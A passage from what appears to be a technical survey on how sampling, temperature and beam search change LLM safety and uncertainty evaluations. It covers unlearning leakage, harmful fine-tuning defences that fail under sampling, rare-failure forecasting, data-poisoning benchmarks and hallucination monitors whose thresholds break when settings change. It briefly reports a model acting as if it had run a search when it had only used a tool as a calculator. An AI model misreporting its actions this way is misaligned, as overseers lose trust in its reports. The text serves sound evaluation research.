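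| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 | Kept facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 | 0.377 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

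Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. But the retrained model's score also rises, from 0.169 to 0.622, even though it never saw the authors it is asked about, so a good part of every score must come from lucky guesses or a lenient scorer. A better sign of remaining memory is how far a model scores above the retrained model. For NPO, that excess grows from about 4 points at k = 1 to 12 points at k = 128, which supports the claim that sampling exposes knowledge NPO left behind. BLUR-NPO and LoUK score below the retrained model at every k, so their rising curves are not evidence of memory.

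MUSE-News is a set of questions about BBC articles, and replies are scored by how many of the answer's words they contain. Leak@k for NPO rose from 0.23 with one sample to 0.94 with 128, and for BLUR-NPO it rose from 0.12 to 0.79. The correct answers are short keywords, such as a bus route number, which a model can also produce by chance. In one example, the retrained model, which had not seen the article, produced the right route number in 64 tries.

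The third benchmark, WMDP, asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The model trained with a method called RMU leaked more as k grew, both when it chose an option and when it answered in its own words. The model trained with NPO stayed at 26% for every k, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. But the training had damaged the model, so this was not a success. When offered a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", it chose that 94.2% of the time, and its free-form answers were often gibberish. A flat leakage curve is therefore a good sign only if the model can still answer other questions.

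Greedy tests are still useful for comparing methods, since Reisizadeh and colleagues found that methods mostly keep the same ranking under sampling. The ranking can change when many samples are drawn. On TOFU, for example, LoUK leaks less than BLUR-NPO with up to 64 samples but more with 128.

### Stable averages and unstable questions

Under greedy decoding, the NPO model revealed the forgotten fact on 19.0% of TOFU questions. At T = 1, 20.5% of its sampled answers did so. These averages are close because two opposite changes nearly cancel, much as flips in opposite directions did for refusals. On the 81% of questions where the greedy answer did not reveal the fact, the average leak rate rose from zero to 10.7%. On the 19% where it did, the rate fell from 100% to 62.4%. An evaluator who compared only the overall averages would wrongly conclude that decoding hardly matters.

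The same caution applies to *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that corrupt a model's training data. On three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacks succeeded 38.4% of the time under greedy decoding and 38.9% at T = 0.7 with mild truncation. The 16 attack configurations also kept almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.991. This is good evidence that the average success of these attacks doesn't depend on which of those two settings is used, but it doesn't show how many prompts would trigger the attack at least once in 50 samples.

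### How a single token opens the way

Leaks appear under sampling because each token changes the probabilities of the tokens after it. Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 500 answers per question from an unlearned model and examined the ones that leaked. One question asked the price of a driving test, and the forgotten answer was £45.50. After the pound sign, the "4" had an average probability of only 0.18, while later characters of the price had averages of 0.64 and then 0.86. These averages cover just two leaking answers, so the exact values mean little, but the pattern matches Kaya's finding that two forced tokens can undo many refusals. Unlearning had made the start of the answer unlikely, but the rest remained likely once the model had begun it. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it never begins the answer.

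This also helps explain why top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. On TOFU, leakage hardly grew with k at T = 1 and top-p = 0.2, but grew clearly at T = 0.2 and top-p = 1. With top-p at 0.2, the most likely token is often the only candidate, so sampling is close to greedy decoding even at T = 1. Low temperature makes the alternatives rarer but doesn't remove them. At T = 0.2, the odds between two tokens are raised to the fifth power, so a token half as likely as the most likely one becomes 1/32 as likely. If those were the only two candidates, the less likely one would still have a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 128 samples. On MUSE-News, raising either setting increased leakage, and top-p again had the larger effect.

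A report that gives only the temperature therefore omits the setting that mattered more in these experiments. An operator could also suppress such leaks with strict truncation, but this would reduce the variety that sampling is meant to provide, and it would work only as long as nobody else controls the settings.

### Training on the leaks

Most unlearning methods train against a fixed list of answers, so a paraphrase can survive. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a method called RULE, which searches for surviving answers by sampling:

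1. An ordinary unlearning method trains the model first.
2. The model generates many answers to each question that it should forget (20 in the TOFU experiment).
3. A scorer picks out the answers that still leak, and these join the list of material to forget. A similar step adds good answers to the list of material to keep.
4. The model trains on the longer lists, and the process repeats, three times in the TOFU experiment.

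On TOFU, RULE reduced leak@128 to 0.041 and slightly improved the score on kept facts. The next best method, PMC, reached 0.149 but lost about a third of that score. RULE also leaks far less than the retrained model, so besides erasing facts, it steers the model away from answers that a model that never learned them would sometimes guess. The procedure took about two hours, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning alone.

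The improvement on MUSE-News was smaller. RULE reduced leak@128 to 0.68, compared with 0.79 for BLUR-NPO, and its score on kept facts was 0.20, against 0.32 for the original model. The test was also harder, because GPT-4o wrote separate training questions that did not overlap with it. On TOFU, RULE trains on the same questions it is later tested on, and the same scorer selects the training examples and grades the result. The MUSE-News result is probably the better guide to how RULE would handle unseen questions.

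### A defence that works only for the top token

Greedy tests can also make defences against harmful fine-tuning look stronger than they are. Some providers let customers train a model further on their own data, and a customer who supplies harmful examples can weaken its refusals. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proposes protecting the model in advance, during the developer's safety training. The method simulates a small harmful update and adds a penalty that limits how much such an update would help the model learn harmful material.

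*The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding*, a 2026 ICML paper, found that after an attack, a model defended this way looks safe under greedy decoding but fails under sampling. The attack moves probability from refusal tokens to compliant ones but leaves a refusal token as the most likely. In the three-token example, the refusal might fall from 0.84 to 0.50 while the compliant opening rises from 0.11 to 0.45. Greedy decoding would still open with a refusal every time, but five samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one compliant opening.

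The paper attributes the failure to Booster simulating only one step of an attack, whereas a real attack takes many. Its proposed remedy acts during the customer's fine-tuning and penalises the shift in probability over the whole attack. This consistently reduced harmfulness under sampling.

### Forecasting from a small test

Sampling every test prompt many times still leaves the prompts that nobody tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. Their basic quantity is the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt shows a given behaviour. It is the p of the earlier formula, and it varies from prompt to prompt. For n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, they define three kinds of risk:

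- **Worst-query risk** is the largest of the n probabilities.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of prompts whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one answer, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even when worst-query risk is tiny. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

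The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution takes one of three standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. If the tail has this shape, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as the score increases. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the point where the share is 1/n, which gives the score to expect from the worst of n prompts. They then convert that score back to a probability.

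On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, so the forecast is 10^−2.67 (about 0.2%) for the worst in 10,000 and 10^−1.78 (about 1.7%) for the worst in 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts and found none that failed more than once in 10,000 answers would have reason to expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to fail about once in 60.

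Jones and colleagues tested the method on model-written requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the prompts. Underestimates matter more because they make a model look safer than it is.

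The average error was still large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for the simpler method. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 prompts had a somewhat smaller average error, 1.3 orders of magnitude. One likely source of error is that the line depends on only ten points, so a few unusual prompts in the test can tilt it.

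Estimating the real elicitation probability by sampling takes a lot of compute, so in most of these experiments Jones and colleagues substituted the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which they could compute in a single pass through the model. This substitute misses the many other sentences a model can use to convey the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew 100 to 500 answers per prompt and searched them for a keyword. The average error for worst-query risk fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, but only 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

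The forecast assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This may not hold in practice, because users can learn from failed attempts or find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of prompts. They tested deployments at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation, far short of the billions of queries that large services receive. A forecast from samples at T = 1 also doesn't directly apply to a deployment at another temperature.

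Jones and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the share of harmful requests that succeeded at least once rose predictably with the number of attempts.

### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

Angell and colleagues removed the need for a fixed target sentence. They estimate the probability that a model gives any answer that a judge would call harmful, using importance sampling, a standard statistical technique for rare events. It draws answers from a second model that produces the behaviour more often, then corrects for the difference. If q(y) is the probability of answer y under the second model and P(y) its probability under the model being tested, the estimate from k answers is

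(1/k) Σ_i [P(y_i) / q(y_i)] · h(y_i)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. An answer that the second model is a thousand times as likely to give counts for a thousandth of a failure. As long as the second model can produce every answer that the tested model can, the estimate is unbiased.

With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. The same number of ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one such failure. The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside developers' own models it works only on open-weight ones. The experiments covered only small models that don't reason before they answer.

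Because the estimates took less compute, Angell and colleagues could also test how much wording matters. They had another model, Grok-3, rephrase 309 of the harmful questions 25 times each without changing their meaning. Elicitation probabilities often moved by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Phi-4, the estimate was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. The 19% comes from the most harmful of 25 versions, so it overstates the effect of a typical rephrasing. The lowest estimates, some below one in a billion, are also far too small to confirm with 10,000 ordinary samples. Still, a low probability for one wording is weak evidence that the probability will be low when another user asks the same thing in different words.

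They then used 30% of the 7,725 rephrased questions to predict the worst-query risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the split was random, so wordings of the same question usually appeared in both sets. The experiment therefore tested prediction for new phrasings of familiar questions and doesn't show how well the method would work for new topics.

### When the prompts themselves change

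*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) showed how strongly such estimates depend on the choice of prompts. It measured how often models run on for at least 20,000 tokens or fall into repetition when given random strings of about 40 tokens. To reach rare cases, the method starts with 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the most extreme answers. It then generates variations on those prompts whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeats. Each round narrows the search to the top tenth, so the final probability is 0.1 for each round, multiplied by the share of prompts that reach the target in the last round. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, three such rounds and a final share of 33.5% give 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.4 at its highest effort was 1.3%.

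The random strings come from the vocabulary of a small auxiliary model, so changing that model changes the mix of strings. This moved the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, fell into repetition on 5.0% of prompts from one auxiliary model and 0.09% from another. Eshra and colleagues warn that none of these figures estimates how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Their open-weight experiments used greedy decoding, so each prompt had exactly one answer, and a behaviour was rare only because few prompts triggered it. An operator who deploys at temperature zero can therefore still encounter a triggering prompt that no test included.

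OpenAI has tested the shared-distribution assumption on real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They compared the rate of misbehaviour in these simulated replies with the rate after release, for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments. The median error was a factor of 1.5. For disallowed content whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts. Across all kinds of misbehaviour that changed by that much, the figure for the simulation was 84%. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation did not beat assuming that each rate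 would stay the same as for the previous model.

The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the rate after release was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in conversations from its own deployment. The largest errors mostly remained, even though the model and conversations now matched production. Without the differences between the simulated and real environments, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a mismatch between their sampling pipeline and the one used in production, which they have since fixed. So for the worst forecasts, how replies were generated mattered more than changes in what users asked.

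Older prompts made the forecasts modestly less accurate. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent OpenAI traffic with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. These results all come from ordinary use of successive versions of one product, and the researchers caution against assuming that the forecasts would hold after a major change in what the model can do.

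Even an accurate simulation can't reliably detect failures below a certain frequency, because it draws only one new reply per conversation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts that limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. By the formula for repeated samples, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. In a service that handles a hundred million conversations, it would occur about ten times on average.

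## Temperature and uncertainty scores

Drawing many answers to one prompt can reveal rare failures. It can also show how unsure a model is about an ordinary question, which helps detect hallucinations (fluent but factually wrong answers). A hallucination monitor gives each answer an uncertainty score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some scores use the log-probabilities of a single answer, while others measure how well several sampled answers agree. Temperature affects both kinds, so a threshold that works at one temperature can fail at another.

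### Scores from a single answer

The simplest score starts from the sequence probability, which is the product of an answer's token probabilities. Its negative logarithm is higher for less likely answers:

U_seq = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

The sum grows with every token, so a long answer can look more uncertain than a short one only because it is longer. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens, L, gives the average per token, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity.

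Mean token entropy uses the whole distribution at each step, not only the probability of the chosen token:

U_ent = −(1/L) Σ_t Σ_i p_t(i) log p_t(i)

Here p_t(i) is the probability of token i at step t. The score is zero if the model puts all its probability on one token at every step. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Monitors that reach a model through an API rarely see its full distribution over next tokens. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) computed token entropy from the few candidates that each API returned, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. GPT-5.4's API returned only one candidate per token, which makes this entropy zero whatever the model's real uncertainty. On a set of finance and law questions, a score based partly on token entropy had an AUROC (called AUC in earlier sections) of 0.621 with one candidate and 0.721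 with three. AUROC here measures how well the score ranks wrong answers above correct ones.

### Scores from several answers

Sampled answers often differ only in wording, so counting distinct texts would overstate how much they disagree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues pioneered in 2023, compares meanings instead. The monitor draws N answers to the same question and uses another model to group those that mean the same thing. If group C_k contains |C_k| answers, then

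SE = −Σ_k p(C_k) log p(C_k), where p(C_k) = |C_k| / N

The score is zero when all the answers share one meaning, and log N when no two do.

A second way to estimate semantic entropy uses sequence probabilities instead of counts. It adds up the probabilities of the distinct answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) compares the two estimators and introduces a Bayesian method that combines counts and probabilities. On average, the Bayesian method needed only 59% as many samples as the existing estimators to detect hallucinations equally well.

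### One question at four temperatures

Suppose a model can answer a question with one of three tokens, each with a different meaning, and their probabilities at T = 1 are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Because each answer is a single token, the entropy over tokens is also the entropy over meanings. The last two columns of the table apply to a monitor that draws ten samples, estimates semantic entropy from the counts and raises an alarm above 0.5 nats.

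| Temperature | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | All ten samples agree | Alarm fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.1 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00 | nearly always | almost never |
| T = 0.5 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.35 | 38% | 24% |
| T = 1 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 | 3% | 85% |
| T = 2 | 0.52, 0.28, 0.20 | 1.02 | 0.2% | 98% |

With perfect estimates, the alarm would always fire at T = 1, where the entropy is 0.80, and never at T = 0.5, where it is 0.35. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, and the alarm fires whenever eight or fewer of them agree.

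The effect grows with answer length because temperature acts on every token. For example, suppose each step of a 20-token answer has two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1. The chance of sampling the more likely token at every step is 12% at T = 1 and 78% at T = 0.5.

Using sequence probabilities instead of counts makes semantic entropy less sensitive to temperature, as long as they are the model's original probabilities. If ten samples at T = 0.5 include the first two answers, those answers still have weights in the ratio of 0.7 to 0.2, and the estimate is at least 0.53. With these weights, the alarm fires 54% of the time at T = 0.5, instead of 24% with counts. At T = 1 it fires 89% of the time. The rate is still lower at T = 0.5 because the second answer often doesn't appear among the ten samples.

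The average single-answer score shifts in a similar way. With the original log-probabilities, the score of any particular answer doesn't depend on temperature. But the model gives its most likely answer more often at T = 0.5, so the average of −log p over its answers falls from 0.80 to 0.49.

### A shifted scale or a worse ranking

If changing the temperature raised or lowered all the scores without changing their order, AUROC would stay the same. The monitor would separate wrong answers from correct ones as well as before, and its operator would only need to move the threshold. A benchmark that reports only AUROC can therefore make a monitor look stable even though its old threshold no longer works.

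Temperature can also change how questions rank by entropy. A question with two equally likely answers has an entropy of 0.69 nats at every temperature, because dividing two equal logits by the same number leaves them equal. The three-answer question has a higher entropy than this at T = 1 (0.80 nats) but a lower one at T = 0.5 (0.35 nats). Adjusting the threshold cannot restore the original ranking. Whether the new ranking is better or worse depends on which question the model is more likely to get wrong.

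A monitor can also lose ranking ability when scores tie. When all the samples for a question agree, semantic entropy is exactly zero, and the monitor can't rank that question against others that score zero. Pawar and colleagues found that this is common even at T = 1 with ten samples. Among questions where the model hallucinated, the share whose samples all agreed ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on a set of financial summaries. On the summaries, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing.

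Token probabilities can help to break such ties. In the single-group cases, Pawar and colleagues found higher median token-based uncertainty for hallucinated answers than for correct ones on six of seven datasets. The overlap was still large: depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the hallucinated answers scored below the median for correct ones.

### Scoring an answer with samples from another temperature

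Many researchers sample at T = 1 to judge an answer generated at a lower temperature. Ciosek and colleagues, following a 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues, generated the answer being judged at T = 0.1 and the comparison samples at T = 1. They did not tune either value, because generating the answers was expensive.

Sampling at a high temperature makes sense because at T = 0.1 the samples would nearly always agree and the score would be close to zero. But the score then measures how the model's original probabilities are divided among possible meanings, not how much the answers users receive would vary. In the three-answer example, the score would be around 0.80 even though users would see the same answer almost every time.

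One advantage is that the score's scale no longer depends on the deployment temperature. However, if an operator changed that temperature and kept sampling at T = 1 for the monitor, the risk behind a given score would still change. If the most likely of the three answers is correct, an answer generated at T = 0.1 is almost always right, while one generated at T = 1 is wrong 30% of the time. The monitor would give both the same score on average. If the most likely answer is wrong, the low-temperature answer is almost always wrong, but its average score is still the same. An operator who picked the threshold to keep errors below a certain rate would therefore need to check it again after changing the deployment temperature.

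Semantic entropy also gives the same score to every answer to a question, including unusual ones. CoCoA, which Vashurin and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead scores the returned answer by multiplying its uncertainty, such as −log p, by its average difference in meaning from the samples. Suppose the difference is 0 for the same meaning and 1 for a different one. With samples at T = 1, the most likely answer in the example would score about 0.36 × 0.3 = 0.11 on average, and the second would score 1.61 × 0.8 = 1.29. A monitor could then flag the second answer but not the first.

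Even T = 1 doesn't fully specify the sampling distribution, which also depends on settings such as top-p. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 hallucination detectors, uses five samples per question, drawn at T = 1 with top-p at 0.9. In the three-answer example, this top-p setting removes the third answer and lowers the entropy from 0.80 to 0.53.

Li and colleagues point out that studies of detectors are hard to compare because they use different models, prompts and decoding settings. In their own tests of Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity beat semantic entropy, with AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.66 averaged over eight question-answering datasets. Ciosek and colleagues tested the same model with five samples and found the reverse on TriviaQA, where count-based semantic entropy reached 0.775, against 0.614 for the log-probability of a low-temperature answer. The studies differed in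 truncation, datasets and the exact single-answer score, among other things, so neither result shows that one family of scores is generally better.

### Does a higher temperature improve detection?

Pawar and colleagues tested five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures generally reduced the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group, which should mean fewer ties, but they did not consistently raise detection AUROC.

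The paper's "stacked" detectors, classifiers trained on both token probabilities and semantic features, showed the clearest contrast between datasets. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, average AUROC rose from 0.634 at T = 0.5 to 0.706 at T = 1.2. The share of single-group questions fell from 0.89 to 0.79 as the temperature rose, giving the detectors more disagreement to use. On AmbigQA, average AUROC peaked at 0.700 at T = 0.5 and fell to 0.461 at T = 1.2, slightly worse than guessing. The share of single-group questions on AmbigQA was also highest at T = 0.5, so too little disagreement can't have been the main problem there.

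A likely reason is that answers can vary without any of them being wrong. One AmbigQA question asks about the size of a criminal jury, which varies between jurisdictions, so the dataset accepts several numbers, including 6, 7, 12 and 15. A higher temperature produces more of these answers and raises the uncertainty score, but the extra variation doesn't help identify errors.

Each dataset has only about 200 questions, and at T = 1 the 95% confidence intervals for the stacked detectors were about 0.2 wide on both. The 0.07 improvement on HotpotQA could therefore be due to chance. The 0.24 drop on AmbigQA is harder to attribute to chance, although it compares the best of five temperatures with a much worse one. The detectors also combined many features, so the results don't isolate the effect of temperature on semantic entropy.

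Pawar and colleagues recommend choosing the number of samples, the temperature and the threshold together for each model and dataset. This requires labelled examples of correct and wrong answers, ideally with some held back for a final check, because the temperature that does best on a small test will usually do less well on new questions. Tuning token entropy takes little compute if the monitor has the full set of logits, because it can recompute the entropy of a given answer at any temperature. Semantic entropy based on counts needs new samples for each temperature.

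### Errors the model is sure of

Changing the temperature cannot separate the uncertainty scores of two questions for which the model has the same probabilities. If the model gives its answer to each question a probability of 0.99 but only one answer is right, the two scores still match at every temperature. Raising the temperature makes both answers look less certain, so a monitor with a fixed threshold that flags the wrong answer will also flag the right one.

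A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it is able to give the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on factual questions. They selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then asked the same questions in other prompts with equivalent meaning. They found high-certainty wrong answers in 9% to 43% of cases, in both base models and models trained to follow instructions. Some methods for reducing hallucinations that worked well on average did disproportionately badly on these errors.

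The count of high-certainty errors depends partly on how researchers measure certainty. Simhi and colleagues separate high from low certainty with a threshold on a score. If that score uses temperature-adjusted probabilities, a lower temperature will push more errors over the threshold. In the three-answer example, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises one answer's probability from 0.7 to 0.91. If that answer is wrong, it would then count as a high-certainty error under a threshold of 0.9, although the model has not changed.

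### Log-probabilities before and after temperature

Whether a monitor receives adjusted probabilities depends on the serving software. By default, vLLM returns raw log-probabilities, computed before temperature is applied. According to the vLLM user guide, these do not reflect the adjusted probabilities used for sampling. An optional mode returns processed log-probabilities, computed after repetition penalties, temperature and truncation are applied. The Transformers library also offers both kinds of output. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, "logits" are unprocessed and "scores" are processed.

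If a monitor is designed for raw probabilities but receives processed ones, the model looks too confident at low temperatures. The most likely answer in the example has a raw probability of 0.7, but its processed probability is 0.91 at T = 0.5 and above 0.9999 at T = 0.1. Truncation can have the same effect. With top-p at 0.5, only the most likely answer remains, so its processed probability is 1 and its uncertainty score is zero. This happens at every step where one token has at least half the probability. At high temperatures without truncation, the model looks too uncertain and the monitor raises too many alarms.

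The mistake can also distort scores that compare several answers. The Bayesian method of Ciosek and colleagues can work with a single sample when that answer has a probability close to one, because the alternatives must then have little combined probability. If the monitor gave the method processed values from T = 0.1, the resulting score would indicate that the model was certain, although the alternatives have a combined probability of 0.3 at T = 1.

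Greedy decoding is an exception in vLLM because the software doesn't divide the logits by a temperature. Even in processed mode, the most likely answer therefore has a probability of 0.7 if no other adjustment applies. If an operator lowered the temperature from 0.1 to 0, the uncertainty score would rise from almost zero to 0.36, even though users would keep getting the same answer.

Mistaking raw values for processed ones matters when a monitor needs to know how often the deployed system will give a particular answer. The third answer has a raw probability of 10%, but the system gives it only 2% of the time at T = 0.5 and 20% of the time at T = 2. If that answer were harmful, an estimate of its elicitation probability from raw values would be about five times the true value at T = 0.5 and half the true value at T = 2.

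Raw values can also make a restriction look like uncertainty. vLLM computes them before it removes any tokens that the operator has banned. If the first answer's token is banned, the program has to return the second or third answer, whose raw scores of 1.61 and 2.30 would set off many alarms. The program would be returning a less likely answer because of the ban, not because the model was uncertain.

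A monitor can convert raw probabilities to another temperature by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one. This requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but most APIs return only a few candidates. The difference between two log-probabilities is easier to convert, because temperature divides it by T. Operators can use this to find out whether an undocumented service returns raw or processed values. They can turn off truncation and penalties, send the same prompt at T = 1 and T = 0.5, and compare the gap between the log-probabilities of the two most likely first tokens. In the three-answer example, the gap is 1.25 at T = 1. At T = 0.5, it stays at 1.25 if the values are raw and doubles to 2.51 if they are processed.

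## Beam search and confidence in an answer

Beam search looks for one of the model's most probable answers without random sampling, and collects several others on the way. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe found in *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) that it often makes uncertainty scores worse, while Fadeeva and colleagues found that it improves them. But Hashimoto's group scored the answer that beam search returned, whereas Fadeeva's mainly used it to list alternatives to a greedy answer.

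### A search through a small tree

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer because it commits to each token without checking what could follow. Suppose a model has to say where someone was born, and these are all the answers it can give:

| First token | Next token | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| New (0.5) | York (0.4) | 0.20 |
| New (0.5) | Orleans (0.3) | 0.15 |
| New (0.5) | Haven (0.3) | 0.15 |
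| San (0.4) | Francisco (0.9) | 0.36 |
| San (0.4) | Diego (0.1) | 0.04 |
| Boston (0.1) | none | 0.10 |

Greedy decoding picks "New" and then "York", an answer with a probability of 0.20. Beam search with a width of two works as follows:

1. It scores the three first tokens and keeps the two most probable, "New" and "San".
2. It extends both in every possible way, which gives five answers, and again keeps the top two: San Francisco (0.36) and New York (0.20).
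3. Both answers are complete, so it returns the more probable one, San Francisco.

Beam search with a width of one is the same as greedy decoding (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021), and computation grows in proportion to the width. The search can still miss the best answer by dropping its opening at an early step. It also tends to favour short answers, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability. The textbook's version corrects for this by dividing each candidate's log-probability by L^α, where L is the candidate's length and α is a number the user chooses.

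### The prediction-rejection ratio

Both groups judge uncertainty scores by the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. It treats the monitor as a filter that discards the most uncertain answers first, and it tracks the average quality of the answers that remain. Plotting that average against the share discarded gives a curve, and the ratio compares the areas under three such curves:

PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_best − A_random)

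A_score is the area when the monitor discards answers by uncertainty, A_random is the area when it discards them at random, and A_best is the area when it always discards the worst remaining answer. A perfect ranking has a PRR of 1 and a random one has a PRR of 0. A negative PRR means the monitor tends to discard the better answers.

For example, take four answers, two right and two wrong. Discarding the wrong ones first gives average qualities of 0.50, 0.67, 1 and 1 as the number of remaining answers falls from four to one. If the monitor instead discards a wrong answer, then a right one, then a wrong one, the averages are 0.50, 0.67, 0.50 and 1. Random discarding gives 0.50 throughout. The excess over 0.50 totals 0.67 for the monitor and 1.17 for the best order, so the PRR is 0.67/1.17, or 0.57.

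Hashimoto and colleagues leave A_random out of their printed formula, but they must subtract it, because some of their values are negative. They also multiply the ratio by 100, and all the results below use that scale. Like AUROC, the PRR depends only on the ranking, but it also works with graded measures of quality, so it suits translations and summaries as well as answers that are either right or wrong.

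### Scoring the answer that the search returns

In their main experiments, Hashimoto and colleagues tested up to nine deterministic decoding rules on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. All three had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The tasks were trivia questions, one-sentence news summaries, German-to-English translation and Python programming. For each rule, they scored the returned answer by its sequence probability and by its mean token entropy. The beam width was 3, 5 or 7, depending on the task. The table gives the average PRR. For Llama2-7B-Chat, the averages are calculated from the paper's individual results, because its printed averages don't match them.

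| Model and score | Greedy | Beam search | Contrastive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-RLHF, sequence probability | 23.60 | 13.96 | 24.01 |
| Llama3-8B-RLHF, token entropy | 22.36 | 4.15 | 23.44 |
| Zephyr-7B-β, sequence probability | 30.45 | 26.53 | 31.43 |
| Zephyr-7B-β, token entropy | 26.82 | 22.54 | 28.14 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat, sequence probability | 24.60 | 23.54 | 24.47 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat, token entropy | 18.91 | 15.09 | 19.38 |

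Contrastive search chooses among the few most probable tokens but penalises any token whose hidden state closely resembles an earlier token's, which reduces repetition. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that it gives the best uncertainty scores on average. Its lead over greedy decoding is at most about 1.3 points, and the programming task alone has a standard error of 5 to 10 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

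The loss from beam search is harder to dismiss. Token entropy did worse with beam search than with greedy decoding in all six models, including the three further chat models in the appendix, and sequence probability did worse in five. The exception was Llama2-13B-Chat, where the PRR rose from 30.22 to 35.19 for sequence probability but fell from 29.38 to 19.37 for token entropy.

Most of the large drop for Llama3-8B-RLHF comes from translation, which counts three times in the average, once for each of its three quality measures. With one of these measures, Comet, the PRR for sequence probability fell from 82.27 to 48.11. On news summaries, it rose from 15.23 to 38.32 when quality was measured by word overlap with a reference summary, but only from −2.44 to 2.64 when quality was measured by factual consistency.

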